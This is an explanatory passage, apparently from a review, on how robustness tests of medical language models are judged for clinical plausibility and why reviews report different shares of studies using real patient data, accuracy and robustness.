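A robustness test can also be a poor guide to clinical use if no doctor or patient would enter the inputs it uses. Chang and colleagues examined 33 robustness studies of medical language models in general, published up to September 2025. Two physicians judged whether each test used questions that a clinician could plausibly ask in routine work. They allowed questions containing incorrect information, since real notes contain mistakes. Eleven studies (33%) passed, three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 failed.

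| Reason for failing | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right |
| Workflow violation | 3 | Replacing medical terms with an artificial placeholder |
| Attribute mutation | 1 | Telling the model to swap the patient's gender |

The same problem can often be tested in a realistic or an unrealistic way. For example, missing laboratory results are normal in practice, and a clinician might write "not available". If a test instead uses a placeholder that never appears in medical records, it tests how the model handles a strange format as well as missing information.

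An implausible test can still reveal a weakness in a model. Attackers do not behave like clinicians, so a security test may need to include instructions hidden in an image, which the physicians classed as intentional misrepresentation. Such a test cannot show how often the model would fail with ordinary patients. Chang and colleagues recommend using both plausible and implausible tests.

Some of the reviewers' classifications are debatable. They put Safrai's 2024 test of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice under intentional misrepresentation, although small talk is part of many consultations. The gender swap is also borderline. No clinician would ask for one, but each version of the case could describe a real patient, and comparing the two shows whether gender alone changes the advice. The reviewers acknowledge that their judgements are partly subjective. Four of the review's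 five authors wrote one of the 11 studies that passed.

Involving suitable experts may make a test more realistic, but doesn't guarantee it. Of the 19 studies with experts from the relevant medical field, eight (42%) passed, compared with three of the other 14 (21%). The samples are too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. Nearly all 33 studies also tested isolated prompts, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new information arrives.

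### Why the percentages differ

Reviews disagree even on how many studies used real patient data. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies, again of language models in general. The next table compares their result with those from three of the other reviews.

| Review | Models covered | Search ended | Studies | Real patient data |
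|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | General | February 2024 | 519 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (eye care) | General | November 2024 | 187 | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | General | September 2025 | 4,609 | 23% |
| Bednarczyk and colleagues | Mostly fine-tuned | June 2024 | 30 | 93% |

The 93% comes from a review limited to summaries of clinical documents, for which researchers usually need patient records. The other reviews include many studies that gave chatbots examination questions. In the eye-care review, another 26% of the studies did not describe their data well enough to classify, so the true share could be from 24% to 50%.

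Studies that use real patient data can also lack rigour. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were randomised trials that used such data. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. With 30 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so many of these studies could not measure even accuracy precisely.

"Accuracy" can also mean either performance in general or one particular measure of it. In *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (2026), all 40 studies evaluated performance, but only half reported accuracy itself. Others used measures such as F1 or sensitivity (another name for recall). A reviewer who counts all these measures as accuracy will find that a much higher share of studies report it than one who counts only accuracy itself, even if both read the same papers.

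The definitions of robustness differ even more. Bedi and colleagues reported that 14.8% of studies measured robustness, or about 77 studies by February 2024. Chang and colleagues found none from 2023 and only six from 2024. They required a robustness test with results and a basis for comparison, excluded summarisation without decision support, and treated stable answers to a repeated question as separate from robustness. A study counted by Bedi and colleagues could therefore easily fail to meet Chang and colleagues' criteria.

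These percentages therefore should not be averaged. The two shares for robustness in general reviews, 14.8% and 6.9%, have a mean of 10.9%. Pooling the studies gives about 94 out of 766, or 12.3%. Neither figure estimates the share of studies that meet any single definition of robustness. Pooling could also count some studies twice, because the two search periods overlap.

The lower figure in the later review does not show that robustness testing became less common. To measure a trend, one team would have to apply the same definition to the full text of papers from each year. To learn about fine-tuning, the team would also need to count papers on fine-tuned models separately.
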